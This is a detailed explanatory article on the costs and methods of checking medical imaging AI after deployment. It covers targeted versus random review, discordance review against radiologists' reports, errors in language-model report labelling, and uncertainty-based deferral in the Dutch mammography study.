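A laboratory test is more objective but can cost more than the examination it checks. *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Johnson, Isooba and colleagues, 2026) found that screening one person in Uganda with an AI-read X-ray cost $4.41. Collecting and testing sputum and returning the result added about $18 for each person tested. The programme tested mainly people whom the AI had flagged, so its results don't show how many cases the AI missed. Testing the roughly 76,000 people whose X-rays scored below the AI's threshold would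 have cost about $1.4 million, about twice the $664,000 spent on the whole programme. Testing a random 5% of them would have cost about $69,000.

**Linking the AI's output to the report.** Staff have to match each AI result to the radiologist's report before they can compare them, and the two are often stored in different systems. Bashir and colleagues' estimates exclude the cost of connecting AI to hospital systems. In Germany, first and second readers need a digital platform to exchange lung scans, but insurers refuse to pay for one because the screening guidelines don't mention it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *First signals from Germany's lung cancer screening* (2026). The insurers suggested sending the scans through a secure medical messaging service that accepts attachments of up to 500 megabytes, but the radiologists' professional association considers it unsuitable for this.

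Language software could save staff from reading the reports, but only one of the 16 radiologists in the interview study described using it. Others doubted it was accurate enough, and a hospital would have to spend time testing both the software and the AI.

**Software.** A hospital that uses a second AI product to check the first must pay for both. Garg and colleagues put a licence for one chest X-ray product at $9,000. Some products that Bashir and colleagues studied come with a perpetual licence and unlimited readings, while others cost between $0.20 and $2 per X-ray. A charge per X-ray makes it expensive to run a second product on every examination to find the few worth reviewing.

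Review also requires meetings to discuss the errors and decide what to do about them. Radiologists in the interview study wanted AI governance groups to include medical physicists, trainees and patients as well as radiologists. Six people meeting for an hour every month would use 72 person-hours a year, enough time to reread 500 head CTs at the veterans' service's pace.

**Delay to other patients.** In an hour spent on review, a radiologist could have reported about seven new head CTs. None of the tuberculosis costings includes the cost of this delay. A department can reduce the harm by auditing old cases at quiet times, but a review meant to correct a patient's result before treatment can't wait for a quiet time.

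### What it costs to find one error

To see how these costs relate to the number of errors found, suppose a hospital's AI processes 10,000 scans a year and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. When a reviewer checks a scan with an error, they recognise the error 80% of the time. Each review costs €49.56, the German fee for a second reading, and we leave out all other costs for now.

| | Reread everything | Random 5% | Targeted 5% |
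|---|---|---|---|
| Scans reviewed | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of review | €495,600 | €24,780 | €24,780 |
| AI errors among them | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer finds | 80 | 4 | 40 |
| Cost per error found | €6,195 | €6,195 | €620 |

Taking a random sample cuts the bill by 95%, but it also cuts the number of errors found by 95%, so each error costs as much to find as before. The targeted review costs the same as the random one and finds ten times as many errors, because one in ten of its cases contains an error instead of one in a hundred. In general,

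cost per error found = price of one review / (yield × share of errors the reviewer recognises)

where yield is the share of reviewed cases that contain an AI error. The number of reviews does not appear in the formula. A hospital can lower the cost per error by paying less for each review, using a better reviewer or choosing cases with a higher yield. The reviewer here already recognises 80% of errors, so even a perfect one would reduce the cost by only a fifth. Yield has much more room to improve.

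The targeted column assumes that half of the AI's errors fall among the 5% of scans chosen for review, which is a demanding assumption. Even then, the hospital would miss 60 of the 100 errors. It could find another 40 by rereading the remaining 9,500 scans, at a cost of about €11,800 per additional error found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the errors affect patients. Random reviews also let the hospital estimate how often the AI errs overall, a benefit the table does not show.

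The cost of finding an error depends as much on the 1% error rate as on the price of a review. In the earlier head CT example, with a prevalence of 2.7%, only about one unflagged scan in 600 contained a missed bleed. At the same price and with the same reviewer, finding each missed bleed by checking unflagged scans at random would cost about €37,000. False alarms are much cheaper to find because staff need only check flagged scans, and in ordinary clinical use the radiologist has often already rejected the false alarm. A programme that counts both kinds of error together can therefore report a low cost per error while finding hardly any missed bleeds.

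### Targeting has its own costs

The example assumed that choosing the cases was free, but the Ugandan programme had to X-ray everyone to decide whom to test. The AI scored each X-ray, and people who scored above a threshold could have a sputum test. Johnson and colleagues calculated that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 would more than double the share of positive tests, from 3.5% to 7.6%. But the cost of each positive result would fall only from $1,299 to $1,151, because the programme would still have to pay for all the X-rays. It would also find fewer cases, 4.8 per thousand people screened instead of 5.6.

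The saving would be much larger if the disease were more common. If the same number of sputum tests produced twice as many positive results, the cost per positive result would halve to $650. The programme would find more cases for the same money, whereas a higher threshold saves money on tests but misses some cases.

The same applies to reviewing AI. Suppose the software and staff time needed to pick out suspicious cases cost the hospital €20,000 a year. Its 500 targeted reviews would then cost €44,780 in all, or about €1,120 for each of the 40 errors found. That is less than a fifth of the cost per error with random review. But a smaller hospital with 1,000 scans a year would review 50 and find only four errors. If it had to pay the same €20,000, each error found would cost about €5,600, and it would gain little from targeting.

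Sharing the fixed costs would help small hospitals most. The Royal College of Radiologists wants a single national monitoring system for the NHS, with a simple way for clinicians to flag errors and quick warnings to departments, though it accepts that this would take time to build. Some radiologists in the interview study preferred to work through regional imaging networks. A small example already exists in the German city-state of Bremen, where the radiologists' association is organising cooperation between three lung centres and all the radiologists in the region. AuntMinnieEurope reports that this has reduced the hospitals' IT work.

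Suppliers could also help cover the cost, since hospitals do some of the suppliers' post-market surveillance. Two of the radiologists interviewed thought it fair for suppliers to compensate hospitals for performance data, perhaps with a discount or paid research time.

### Does checking cancel the time that AI saves?

One radiologist in the interview study objected that AI is sold as a way to reduce radiologists' workload, and that asking them to click a button after every case defeats the purpose. How much time checking adds depends on the kind of checking. If each click takes five seconds, clicking after 10,000 cases takes 14 hours. Rereading 5% of 10,000 head CTs takes 72 hours, and rereading all of them takes 1,440 hours.

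If the AI saves a radiologist one minute per scan, it saves 167 hours over 10,000 scans. Rereading about 12% of the scans would use up that time, so a department could do a modest audit and still save time, but it could not routinely reread every scan. However, few departments in the Royal College's census can have seen their workload fall at all. For the others, every hour of checking adds to the work. They must have another reason to keep the AI, such as finding more disease, and they cannot tell whether it does so without checking.

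Uneven use of the button is a bigger problem than the time it takes. Another radiologist pointed out that some colleagues click and others don't, and that people are more likely to click when the AI is wrong. A department can use the clicks to collect examples of errors, but it can't calculate a reliable error rate from them.

The radiologists proposed to manage the workload by matching the effort to the clinical risk. They would check a tool used in stroke care much more often than a less critical one, and recheck any tool after a change of hardware or software. This is sensible, because a department that checks every product equally will put too much effort into the harmless ones. But it doesn't settle how much checking is enough, and the seriousness of the disease is an incomplete guide. The benefit of a review depends on how likely the case is to contain an error, how likely the reviewer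 is to recognise it, and how much harm the correction would prevent. A stroke tool may need less review than the seriousness of stroke suggests if a radiologist reads every scan within minutes anyway. A tool that clears screening X-rays nobody else will read may need more, even though most of the people screened are healthy.

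## Review cases where the AI and the radiologist's report disagree

Targeted review is worth paying for only if the hospital can tell which cases are likely to contain an AI error. Where a radiologist still reports every scan, the hospital can compare each report with the AI's result. If the AI flags a brain bleed and the report describes a normal scan, one of them is probably wrong, and an expert can find out which. This comparison is called discordance review, and it is the most common check on radiology AI.

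### From the scan to the verdict

Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, automated most of the work for a head CT product made by the company Viz.ai, using 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals. A review programme built on their system would run like this:

1. The AI analyses the scan and sends a yes or no to a database.
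2. Once a day, a script collects the finished reports and cuts out the "impression", the short conclusion in which the radiologist sums up the findings.
3. Language models read the impression and turn it into a label, either "bleed" or "no bleed".
4. Software compares the label with the AI's answer.
5. A radiologist opens the cases that disagree, looks at both the report and the images, and records who was right.

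The last step, rereading the cases that disagree, is easy to skip because software can calculate a sensitivity and a positive predictive value (PPV) without it. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* shows how misleading those figures can be. An AI checked 1,534 CT scans of the heart for blood clots in the lungs and flagged 27. The labelling software found a mention of a clot in only 10 of the 27 reports, so reviewers reread the other 17 scans and their reports. The radiologist had missed a clot in 10 of them, the AI had raised a false alarm in five, and the labelling software had overlooked a clot mentioned in the report in two. The rereading raised the AI's measured PPV from 37% to 81%.

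The reviewer's form therefore needs at least four options: the AI was wrong, the report was wrong, the label was wrong, or nobody can tell. A good record of verdicts can also help explain the errors. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) had radiologists review 200 cases and found that the odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners.

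The AI can flag a finding that the radiologist's report omits, or miss one that the report includes. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds of disagreement for an AI run on emergency chest X-rays at a hospital in Taiwan. The table covers 20,908 patient visits.

| | Report: fracture | Report: no fracture |
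|---|---|---|
| AI: fracture | 431 | 1,357 |
| AI: no fracture | 148 | 18,972 |

Reviewers can look for fractures that the AI missed in the 148 visits in the bottom row, although in some of them the radiologist may have reported a fracture that wasn't there. The 1,357 visits in the top row include both the AI's false alarms and fractures that the radiologist missed. Huang and colleagues followed up only 11 of these visits, in patients who had also had a chest CT, and the CT confirmed some of the fractures that the AI had flagged.

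Reviewing the disagreements greatly reduces the work of finding the AI's misses. The AI reported no fracture in 19,120 visits, and a reviewer who picked from those at random would have to check about 130 to reach one of the 148.

### The early studies mostly caught radiologists' errors

Earlier systems used the same comparison to check the radiologist. AQUARIUS, a method published in 2022, ran an AI over 1,936 head CTs and sent only the 29 disagreements (1.5% of the scans) to human experts, who found six bleeds that the reports had left out.

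*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a scheme that covered 111,674 urgent CT scans over two and a half years. The software emailed the quality team only if the AI gave a high probability of a brain bleed, a broken neck or a clot in the lungs, the report was negative, and the radiologist had not opened the AI's result. 46 scans met all three conditions. In 26 of them, the radiologist had missed a real finding, and staff usually added a correction to the report within 24 hours. The other 20 were false alarms by the AI. The scheme could not detect the AI's own misses, because it only checked scans the AI had flagged.

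*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial software that looks for findings the AI detected and the radiologist's report omitted. The software came from Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink. It was run on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals and found disagreements in 5,289 of them (21%). A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed these in under five hours, about three seconds each, and passed 47 to the hospitals. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 as relevant misses, 25 of them lung nodules. Three of the 12 they rejected were abnormalities already known from earlier images that Oxipit's radiologist could not see.

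Nobody rechecked the 5,242 cases that Oxipit's radiologist dismissed, so they may include a few real misses. Those cases also held most of what could have been learned about the AI from the study. Topff and colleagues attribute the dismissed cases to AI mistakes, unimportant findings and vaguely worded reports, but the form recorded only whether there was a relevant missed finding, so the number due to each cause is unknown. With more options on the form, the reviewer could also have audited the AI's false alarms, but would have needed more than three seconds a case.

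It makes sense to look for radiologists' errors first because doctors treat patients based on the report, so correcting it can still help someone. When the AI misses a bleed that the radiologist reports, the patient already has the right diagnosis, and reviewing the case only helps the hospital learn how its AI fails. That matters when the hospital considers relying on the AI with less supervision.

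To find the AI's misses, the hospital also has to run the comparison the other way, starting from reports that describe a finding and checking whether the AI flagged it. *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT* made both comparisons. The AI missed four of the 50 lung clots that radiologists had reported. It also flagged seven suspected clots that they had not reported, and three of those were real.

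*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* shows more clearly what each direction of disagreement contributes, because experts established the correct findings for head CTs taken after an injury. The AI missed 11 bleeds and raised 46 false alarms. The radiologists' reports missed one bleed and described two that did not exist, and the AI was right about all three. Reviewing disagreements in both directions would have produced 60 cases, and the AI was wrong in 57. A hospital that reviewed only the scans flagged by the AI would have found all 46 false alarms but none of the 11 missed bleeds.

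### Wrong labels create false disagreements

If the language model misreads a report, the AI and the radiologist may appear to disagree when they don't. Flanders and colleagues had nine language models read the same reports and graded the Viz.ai product against four combinations of the models' labels.

| Source of the labels | Apparent sensitivity of the AI | Apparent PPV of the AI |
|---|---|---|
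| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 59% |
| The three best models | 53% | 62% |
| At least five of all nine models | 50% | 71% |
| At least four of eight models (without GPT-4o) | 46% | 74% |

The AI flagged the same 1,469 scans in every row. About 220 of those flags count as false alarms with GPT-4o's labels but as correct with the labels in the bottom row. A hospital that changed its labelling model halfway through the year could wrongly conclude that the AI had improved or deteriorated.

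Two radiologists read 1,726 of the report impressions, including every one where the eight-model label and the AI disagreed. They could not classify 236 of them (14%) because the wording was ambiguous or incomplete. For example, a doctor cannot interpret an impression that reads only "no change" without the previous report. On the other 1,490, the eight-model label was wrong 35% of the time. The published error rates imply that about 420 of these errors were reports without a bleed that the models had labelled as having one. One cause was that the prompt used the term "intracranial" haemorrhage without explaining what it excluded, so the models often counted scalp bruises.

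Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than one, mainly because the group's labels agreed better with the Viz.ai product. This is weak evidence, since they were trying to grade that product. Measured against the radiologists' own reading of the reports, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time and the eight-model vote 65%. But this comparison is biased against the vote, because most of the sample was cases where the vote and the product had disagreed. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) provides better evidence for voting. Radiologists labelled 100 randomly chosen chest CT reports, and a majority vote of several language models matched their labels more closely than any single model did.

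Other studies found far more accurate labels. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o extracted 98.6% of 61,488 labels correctly from reports on arm and hand X-rays. Rohren and colleagues found almost no mistakes by ChatGPT-4 Turbo in their 200 cases. They had developed their instructions on real reports beforehand, which probably helped. They also drew their cases at random from scans the AI had flagged, whereas Flanders and colleagues concentrated on disputed cases.

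Both results can be true of the same labelling system, because label mistakes are concentrated among the disagreements. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 of a hospital's 10,000 scans, and the language model misreads the reports of 100 others. The labels are 99% accurate, yet misread reports cause half of the 200 disagreements.

Rare findings make this worse. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease, and a perfect AI that made no mistakes. If the labelling model recognises every diseased patient but also mislabels 10% of the healthy ones, it produces 1,000 correct positive labels and 900 wrong ones. The perfect AI agrees with only the first 1,000, so its sensitivity appears to be 1,000/1,900, or 53%. (The paper's abstract gives this result for a labelling model that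 mislabels 5%, but the arithmetic for 5% gives 69%.)

The apparent sensitivity of a perfect AI equals the PPV of the labels. PPV falls as a finding becomes rarer, for a language model as for an image-reading AI. All 900 wrong labels are also among the cases with a positive label and a negative AI result, where a reviewer looks for the AI's misses. For an uncommon finding, a hospital should therefore choose instructions that make the language model less likely to label a report positive, even though it will then miss a few real findings.

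A simple precaution is to have somebody read the disputed report before a radiologist opens the images, since recognising a scalp bruise in a sentence takes seconds. The language model's uncertainty can help reviewers choose which reports to reread. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the degree of narrowing in heart arteries from CT reports. The model's answers exactly matched those of expert readers of the same reports for 90% of arteries, and it was more often wrong when its two most likely answers had similar probabilities.

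The same signal was little use for finding arteries where the CT report conflicted with a later invasive test. In a small group with expert labels, the model had labelled the report correctly for 38 of 42 such arteries. A hospital can use a labelling model's uncertainty to find reports the model mislabelled, but this may not identify the disagreements that matter medically.

A department can also avoid the labelling problem by having radiologists enter a set code when they report. One radiologist interviewed by Chow et al. did this for chest X-rays, so that software could compare the code directly with the AI's result. This adds a small task to every report, and it works only if everyone enters the code.

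### Comparing number, size and location floods the reviewers

Lung nodules are harder to compare than head bleeds, which are either present or absent, because a patient can have several nodules and the AI reports a size and a position for each. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared an FDA-cleared product with the radiologists' reports on 650 scans. They required agreement on the presence, number, size, lung lobe and type (solid or partly solid) of nodules. The AI and the report differed on 546 scans (84%). An experienced chest radiologist reviewed the disagreements and sided with the report in all but two.

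On those figures, nearly every reviewed case contained an AI error. But a high yield is useful only if the method also rules out most cases, and a reviewer who opened every disagreement would have skipped only 16% of the scans. In 206 of the 546, the disagreement concerned only nodules or details that would not affect the patient's care.

A strict comparison of many features will almost always produce a long list of disagreements. A patient with three nodules and three features per nodule has nine features to compare. If the AI and the report match on each feature 95% of the time, independently of the others, they match on all nine only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). Size is especially troublesome because two careful people measuring the same nodule may differ by a millimetre.

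The AI may also have been wrong less often than reported. The reviewing radiologist saw the original report along with the AI's output and may have been inclined to trust a colleague's measurement. No biopsy or other test can settle whether a nodule measures 5 mm or 8 mm on a scan. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues also counted some very small nodules as serious misses. They define a nodule that affects care as generally 6 mm or larger, yet two of their published examples of serious misses measure 4 mm and 2 mm.

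The remedy is to compare only the answers to a yes-or-no question that affects treatment, such as whether the patient has a nodule large enough to need follow-up. In this study, 180 of the 650 scans (28%) had a disagreement over detecting a nodule that the researchers considered important. That is a third of what the full comparison produced, but still a heavy load compared with the 7% of visits in the rib-fracture study. An occasional audit can cover size and position, with a tolerance agreed beforehand, such as 2 mm.

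Comparing the locations of findings on the image avoids having to interpret the report's wording, but radiologists rarely draw boxes around what they find. In *Beyond the First Read*, Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) therefore used a research collection of chest X-rays that had such boxes, and deleted some of the boxes to imitate missed findings. Their software found 78% of the deleted boxes, but more than half of its alerts were false.

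### What agreement hides

Discordance review leaves out every case in which the AI and the radiologist make the same mistake. Suppose 500 patients have a disease. The AI finds 450 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, the radiologist finds 455, and both miss the same 15.

| | Report finds the disease | Report misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds the disease | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| AI misses it | 35 | 15 | 50 |
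| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

An expert reviews the 30 and the 35 and gets every one right. The hospital now knows of 485 diseased patients and believes that the other 15 are healthy. It calculates the AI's sensitivity as 450/485, or 92.8%. In general,

apparent sensitivity = true sensitivity / (1 − share of diseased patients missed by both)

which here is 0.90/0.97. An error of 2.8 percentage points may seem tolerable, but the hospital has counted 35 misses when there were 50. The 15 it doesn't know about are also the patients in most danger, since nobody has diagnosed them.

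The other three numbers in the table aren't enough to calculate how many patients both missed. If the AI's misses and the radiologist's were unrelated, the estimate would be 30 × 35 / 420 = 2.5. The true figure in the example is 15 because the same features, such as small size or poor image quality, tend to make both miss a finding.

Few studies measure how often the AI and the radiologist miss the same finding, because researchers also save effort by trusting agreement. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI products assessed 3,902 head CTs. Experts examined the 385 scans that at least one of the five had called positive and confirmed 176 bleeds. Both radiologists had missed eight of these, which were found only because an AI flagged them. Nobody examined the 3,517 scans that all five had called negative, so it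 is unknown how many bleeds all five missed, though the number should be smaller than with only two readers.

Studies that established the truth independently vary in how many misses the AI and the radiologists shared. The head injury study described above had none, because the AI caught the one bleed that the reports left out. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, the AI missed seven scans with lung clots, radiologists working alone missed 17, and radiologists working with the AI missed two. The last figure suggests that few misses were shared, but it is not a direct count, because a radiologist may also reject a correct flag. Shared misses are likely to be much more common with rib fractures. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists in busy departments may miss up to half of these fractures on chest X-rays, so the 18,972 visits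 in which the AI and the report agreed on "no fracture" could include many missed fractures.

A hospital can find out whether the AI and the radiologist missed the same abnormalities only by checking some of the cases on which they agree. This is one of the main uses of a random audit. The hospital also needs this check to find shared false alarms, because a review of disagreements counts them as correct.

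### Reports that depend on the AI, and scans with no report

The calculation above assumed that the radiologist worked independently. If radiologists see the AI's result first, some of them will accept its mistakes. Suppose they overlook 10 of the 35 patients they would otherwise have diagnosed, because the AI called the scans clear. Discordance review then finds only 25 of the AI's 50 misses, and the AI's apparent sensitivity rises to 450/475, or 94.7%, even though the AI has not improved.

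In both the Viz.ai study and the lung-nodule study, radiologists could see the AI's output before writing their reports. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the AI look better than it was, but they argue that radiologists who disagreed with it so often were probably not relying on it much. That is plausible for their hospital, but the argument doesn't apply to a department where the AI and the reports agree 99% of the time. Agreement that high could mean either that the AI is excellent or that radiologists are deferring to it.

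The cleanest solution is shadow mode, which Huang and colleagues used, but it is practical only before launch. In routine use, a hospital can record whether the radiologist opened the AI's result before signing the report and analyse the two groups of cases separately. The scheme in *Cross-Check QA* already collected this information. The groups may differ in other ways, for instance if radiologists skip the AI's result when they are busy or a scan looks easy. German lung screening would avoid this problem if practices recorded the radiologist's first reading, which is made without software.

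Scans that the AI reports autonomously have no radiologist's report to compare. A clinic using Vara's product this way could still count the AI's false alarms from the mammograms that radiologists read. But discordance review would no longer find the AI's most dangerous errors, the cancers it wrongly cleared, because radiologists don't read the cleared mammograms. The clinic could pay radiologists to read a sample of them, but to choose the most suspicious ones it would need a warning sign that does not depend on a human report.

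## Review cases where the AI is uncertain

Reviewers can use the AI's score to spot possible errors without needing a human report. Suppose a product flags every head CT that scores 0.5 or more for a brain bleed. Two scans score 0.03 and 0.46, so neither is flagged, and the hospital's records show the same result for both. A reviewer with time for only one should open the scan that scored 0.46, because a little more noise in the image might have pushed it over the threshold.

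A hospital can use this ranking afterwards to pick cases for targeted review. A screening programme can also build it into the workflow as deferral, a rule that sends uncertain cases to a radiologist and leaves the rest to the AI. Most of the research is about deferral, but both uses work only if the AI is wrong more often where its score indicates doubt.

### Calibration and entropy

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the finding is present. Of all the scans that score 0.2 for a bleed, about 20% should contain one. Deep networks are often overconfident, with scores closer to 0 or 1 than their accuracy justifies. Training can also distort scores. Because cancer is rare in screening, developers often train on batches with a more even mix of cancers and normal images, which inflates the scores of ordinary mammograms. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) used such batches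 in *TRUST* to train software to rule out breast cancer, so they did not treat its outputs as probabilities of cancer.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which cases to review. A model that gave every woman in a screening programme the same score, equal to the prevalence of cancer, would be perfectly calibrated but would not help decide whose mammogram to review. An overconfident model may still rank the cases correctly. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correction that preserves the order of confidence values cannot change which cases a threshold can separate. Calibration matters when a rule relies on the number itself, for example by letting the AI clear every mammogram with a cancer probability below 0.1%.

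Entropy is a common way to turn a probability into a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* of "yes", it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a probability of 0.5, each half of the formula contributes 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible value. At 0.02, the two halves are about 0.11 and 0.03, for a total of about 0.14 bits. A probability of 0.98 also gives about 0.14 bits, because entropy is the same for a confident "yes" as for an equally confident "no".

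For a single yes-or-no probability, sorting by entropy gives the same order as sorting by distance from 0.5. This order can mislead a hospital whose product uses a threshold other than 0.5. If the software flags every scan that scores above 0.1, its least certain decisions are on scans that score near 0.1, where the entropy is only about 0.47 bits. A scan that scores 0.5 is well above that threshold but goes to the top of the list. To find missed bleeds, the hospital should sort the unflagged scans by score and start with the highest.

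### Repeated predictions, ensembles and conformal prediction

A single score doesn't show how stable it is. A developer can test this with Monte Carlo dropout, which means running the same image through the network many times and switching off a different random part of the network each time. If 20 runs all score between 0.02 and 0.05, the result is stable, but if they range from 0.05 to 0.8, it depends on which parts were switched off.

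An ensemble gets a similar spread from several models that the developer trained separately. Five models need about five times the computing of one, and they can all agree and still be wrong. If they all learned from images with few chronic bleeds, they may all miss the same chronic bleed.

Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee. The developer sets aside, say, 999 scans with known answers that were not used in training, and calculates each scan's misfit, which is how far the model's score was from the right answer. A scan with a bleed that scored 0.7 has a misfit of 0.3. The developer uses the 900th smallest misfit as a cut-off. For each new scan, the software calculates the misfit for both "bleed" and "no bleed" and keeps any answer whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off. If it keeps exactly one answer, the AI's result stands, but if it keeps both or neither, the scan goes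 to a radiologist.

The method guarantees that the answers kept will include the right one for at least 90% of new scans on average, however poorly calibrated the model is. This holds because, when the new scan is ranked by misfit alongside the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, and 900 of those are within the cut-off. The new scan must be exchangeable with the 999, meaning that nothing systematic distinguishes it from them. A new scanner or a different mix of patients breaks that assumption, and the software gives no warning that the guarantee no longer holds.

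Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all scans. If 1% of women have cancer, software could satisfy a 99% guarantee by answering "no cancer" every time. Developers can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for women with cancer. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the scans where the software settles on one answer. If it keeps both answers for half the scans, those can't count as errors, so a 10% error rate overall becomes 20% among the other half, which nobody reads.

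For a screening programme, it is more useful to limit the cancer rate among the women whose mammograms nobody reads. Shafie and colleagues calculate an upper limit for that rate from the number of cancers among the cases the model dismisses. They also recalculate the dismissal threshold during training and penalise the model when a cancer comes close to it. On 5,997 Canadian screening cases, 149 of them with cancer, their model could dismiss 19.7% of cases while keeping at least 98% of the cancers for a radiologist. A model with ordinary training could not meet the 98% target at all.

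The limit is loose because the number of cases is small. A model that meets the 98% target dismisses at most two of the 149 cancers. With two cancers among about 1,184 dismissed women, the study's method gives 99% confidence only that the true rate of missed cancers is below about 7 per 1,000. With none, the limit would still be about 4 per 1,000. A programme would need several thousand dismissed women with known outcomes, and no cancers among them, to promise fewer than one missed cancer per 1,000.

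### The Dutch mammography study

*AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, a 2025 study led by Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, tested an uncertainty rule on 41,469 screening examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The examinations included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one. These figures come from *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

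The AI marked suspicious regions on each mammogram, scored each region, and combined the results into a probability of malignancy for the whole examination on a scale from 1 to 100. It also produced a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, two radiologists read the mammogram, as is standard in the Netherlands. Otherwise the AI's probability alone decided the outcome, and the woman was recalled for more tests if it was above a second threshold. The researchers chose both thresholds on half of the women and tested the rule on the other half.

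The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the paper, some came from repeated runs with dropout and others from the probability itself, and each was calculated for either the most suspicious region or all regions. Only three of the eight let the AI take over some examinations without worsening the results. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. The table compares it with the alternatives.

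| Strategy | Examinations that radiologists read | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| AI decides when certain | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.6 |
| AI clears the lowest scores and never recalls | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |
| AI decides everything | 0% | Similar | 52.8 |

The rule cut the number of examinations radiologists read by 38%, with almost no change in the results. However, AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.5 to 7.7 cancers per 1,000, so the true detection rate could be about one per 1,000 lower than with double reading.

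The AI was more accurate when it was certain. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, was 0.96 for the certain examinations and 0.87 for the uncertain ones. In the certain group, the AI found 85.4% of cancers at the radiologists' specificity, compared with 88.9% for double reading. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group contained fewer than 80 cancers, too few to rule out a gap of several percentage points.

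Radiologists also missed more cancers in the mammograms the AI was uncertain about. Double reading found 72.3% of all cancers and 88.9% of those in the certain group, which implies that it found only about 60% in the uncertain group. At the same specificity, the AI found even fewer of the cancers in the uncertain group, so sending those mammograms to radiologists was right. But quality reviewers who reread uncertain cases will probably miss some abnormalities too, and one more reading may not settle which earlier reading was correct.

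Uncertain results were more common in younger women and in those with dense breasts, where normal tissue can hide a tumour. Radiologists would therefore see a harder mix of mammograms under this rule than they do now. The study did not measure reading time, and if the remaining 61.9% of mammograms take longer than average to read, the rule will save less than 38% of reading time.

The AI would have made 19% of the recalls with no radiologist involved, although most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The researchers therefore suggest, as quoted in AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* (2025), letting the AI decide alone only when it is certain that the probability of cancer is low. This would add little reading time. The AI's own recalls are about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations, so radiologists would read 62.4% of mammograms instead of 61.9%. Neither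 version would be lawful in Britain today, because a trained person must evaluate every mammogram.

The study was retrospective, so the researchers worked out what would have happened under the rule using mammograms that radiologists had already read. All the images came from one screening unit and one make of machine. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. She has called for a prospective trial, but no results from one seem to have appeared yet.

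The closest prospective evidence is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women. HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, and Shafie and colleagues cite a 44% cut in reading. But MASAI used the AI's ordinary risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, so a person still read every one. The trial is good evidence for using AI to allocate radiologists' time, but it did not test whether an AI can be trusted alone when it is certain.

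### Do elaborate measures beat the plain probability?

Uncertainty measures that are more demanding to compute have shown little advantage so far. In the Dutch study, simpler measures separated reliable from unreliable results at least as well. An earlier experiment by the same group had a similar result. *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024) compared the spread of repeated predictions with the entropy of the average prediction, using 6,477 suspicious regions from mammograms. The network found 92.1% of malignant regions overall. In the half of regions where it was most certain, it found 96.9% of malignant regions when certainty was judged by one measure and 97.1% by the other, a difference well within the margin of error.

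The table above can't show how much the uncertainty measure added, because the two rules also differ in what they let the AI do. The rule that used only the probability, which left radiologists with 91.1% of the reading, could only clear mammograms. Such a rule can never find more cancers than double reading, and every cancer it wrongly clears is a net loss. A rule that also lets the AI recall women can make up for a few misses with cancers that the radiologists overlooked. Some of the 29-point gap in radiologists' reading therefore probably comes from letting the AI recall women.

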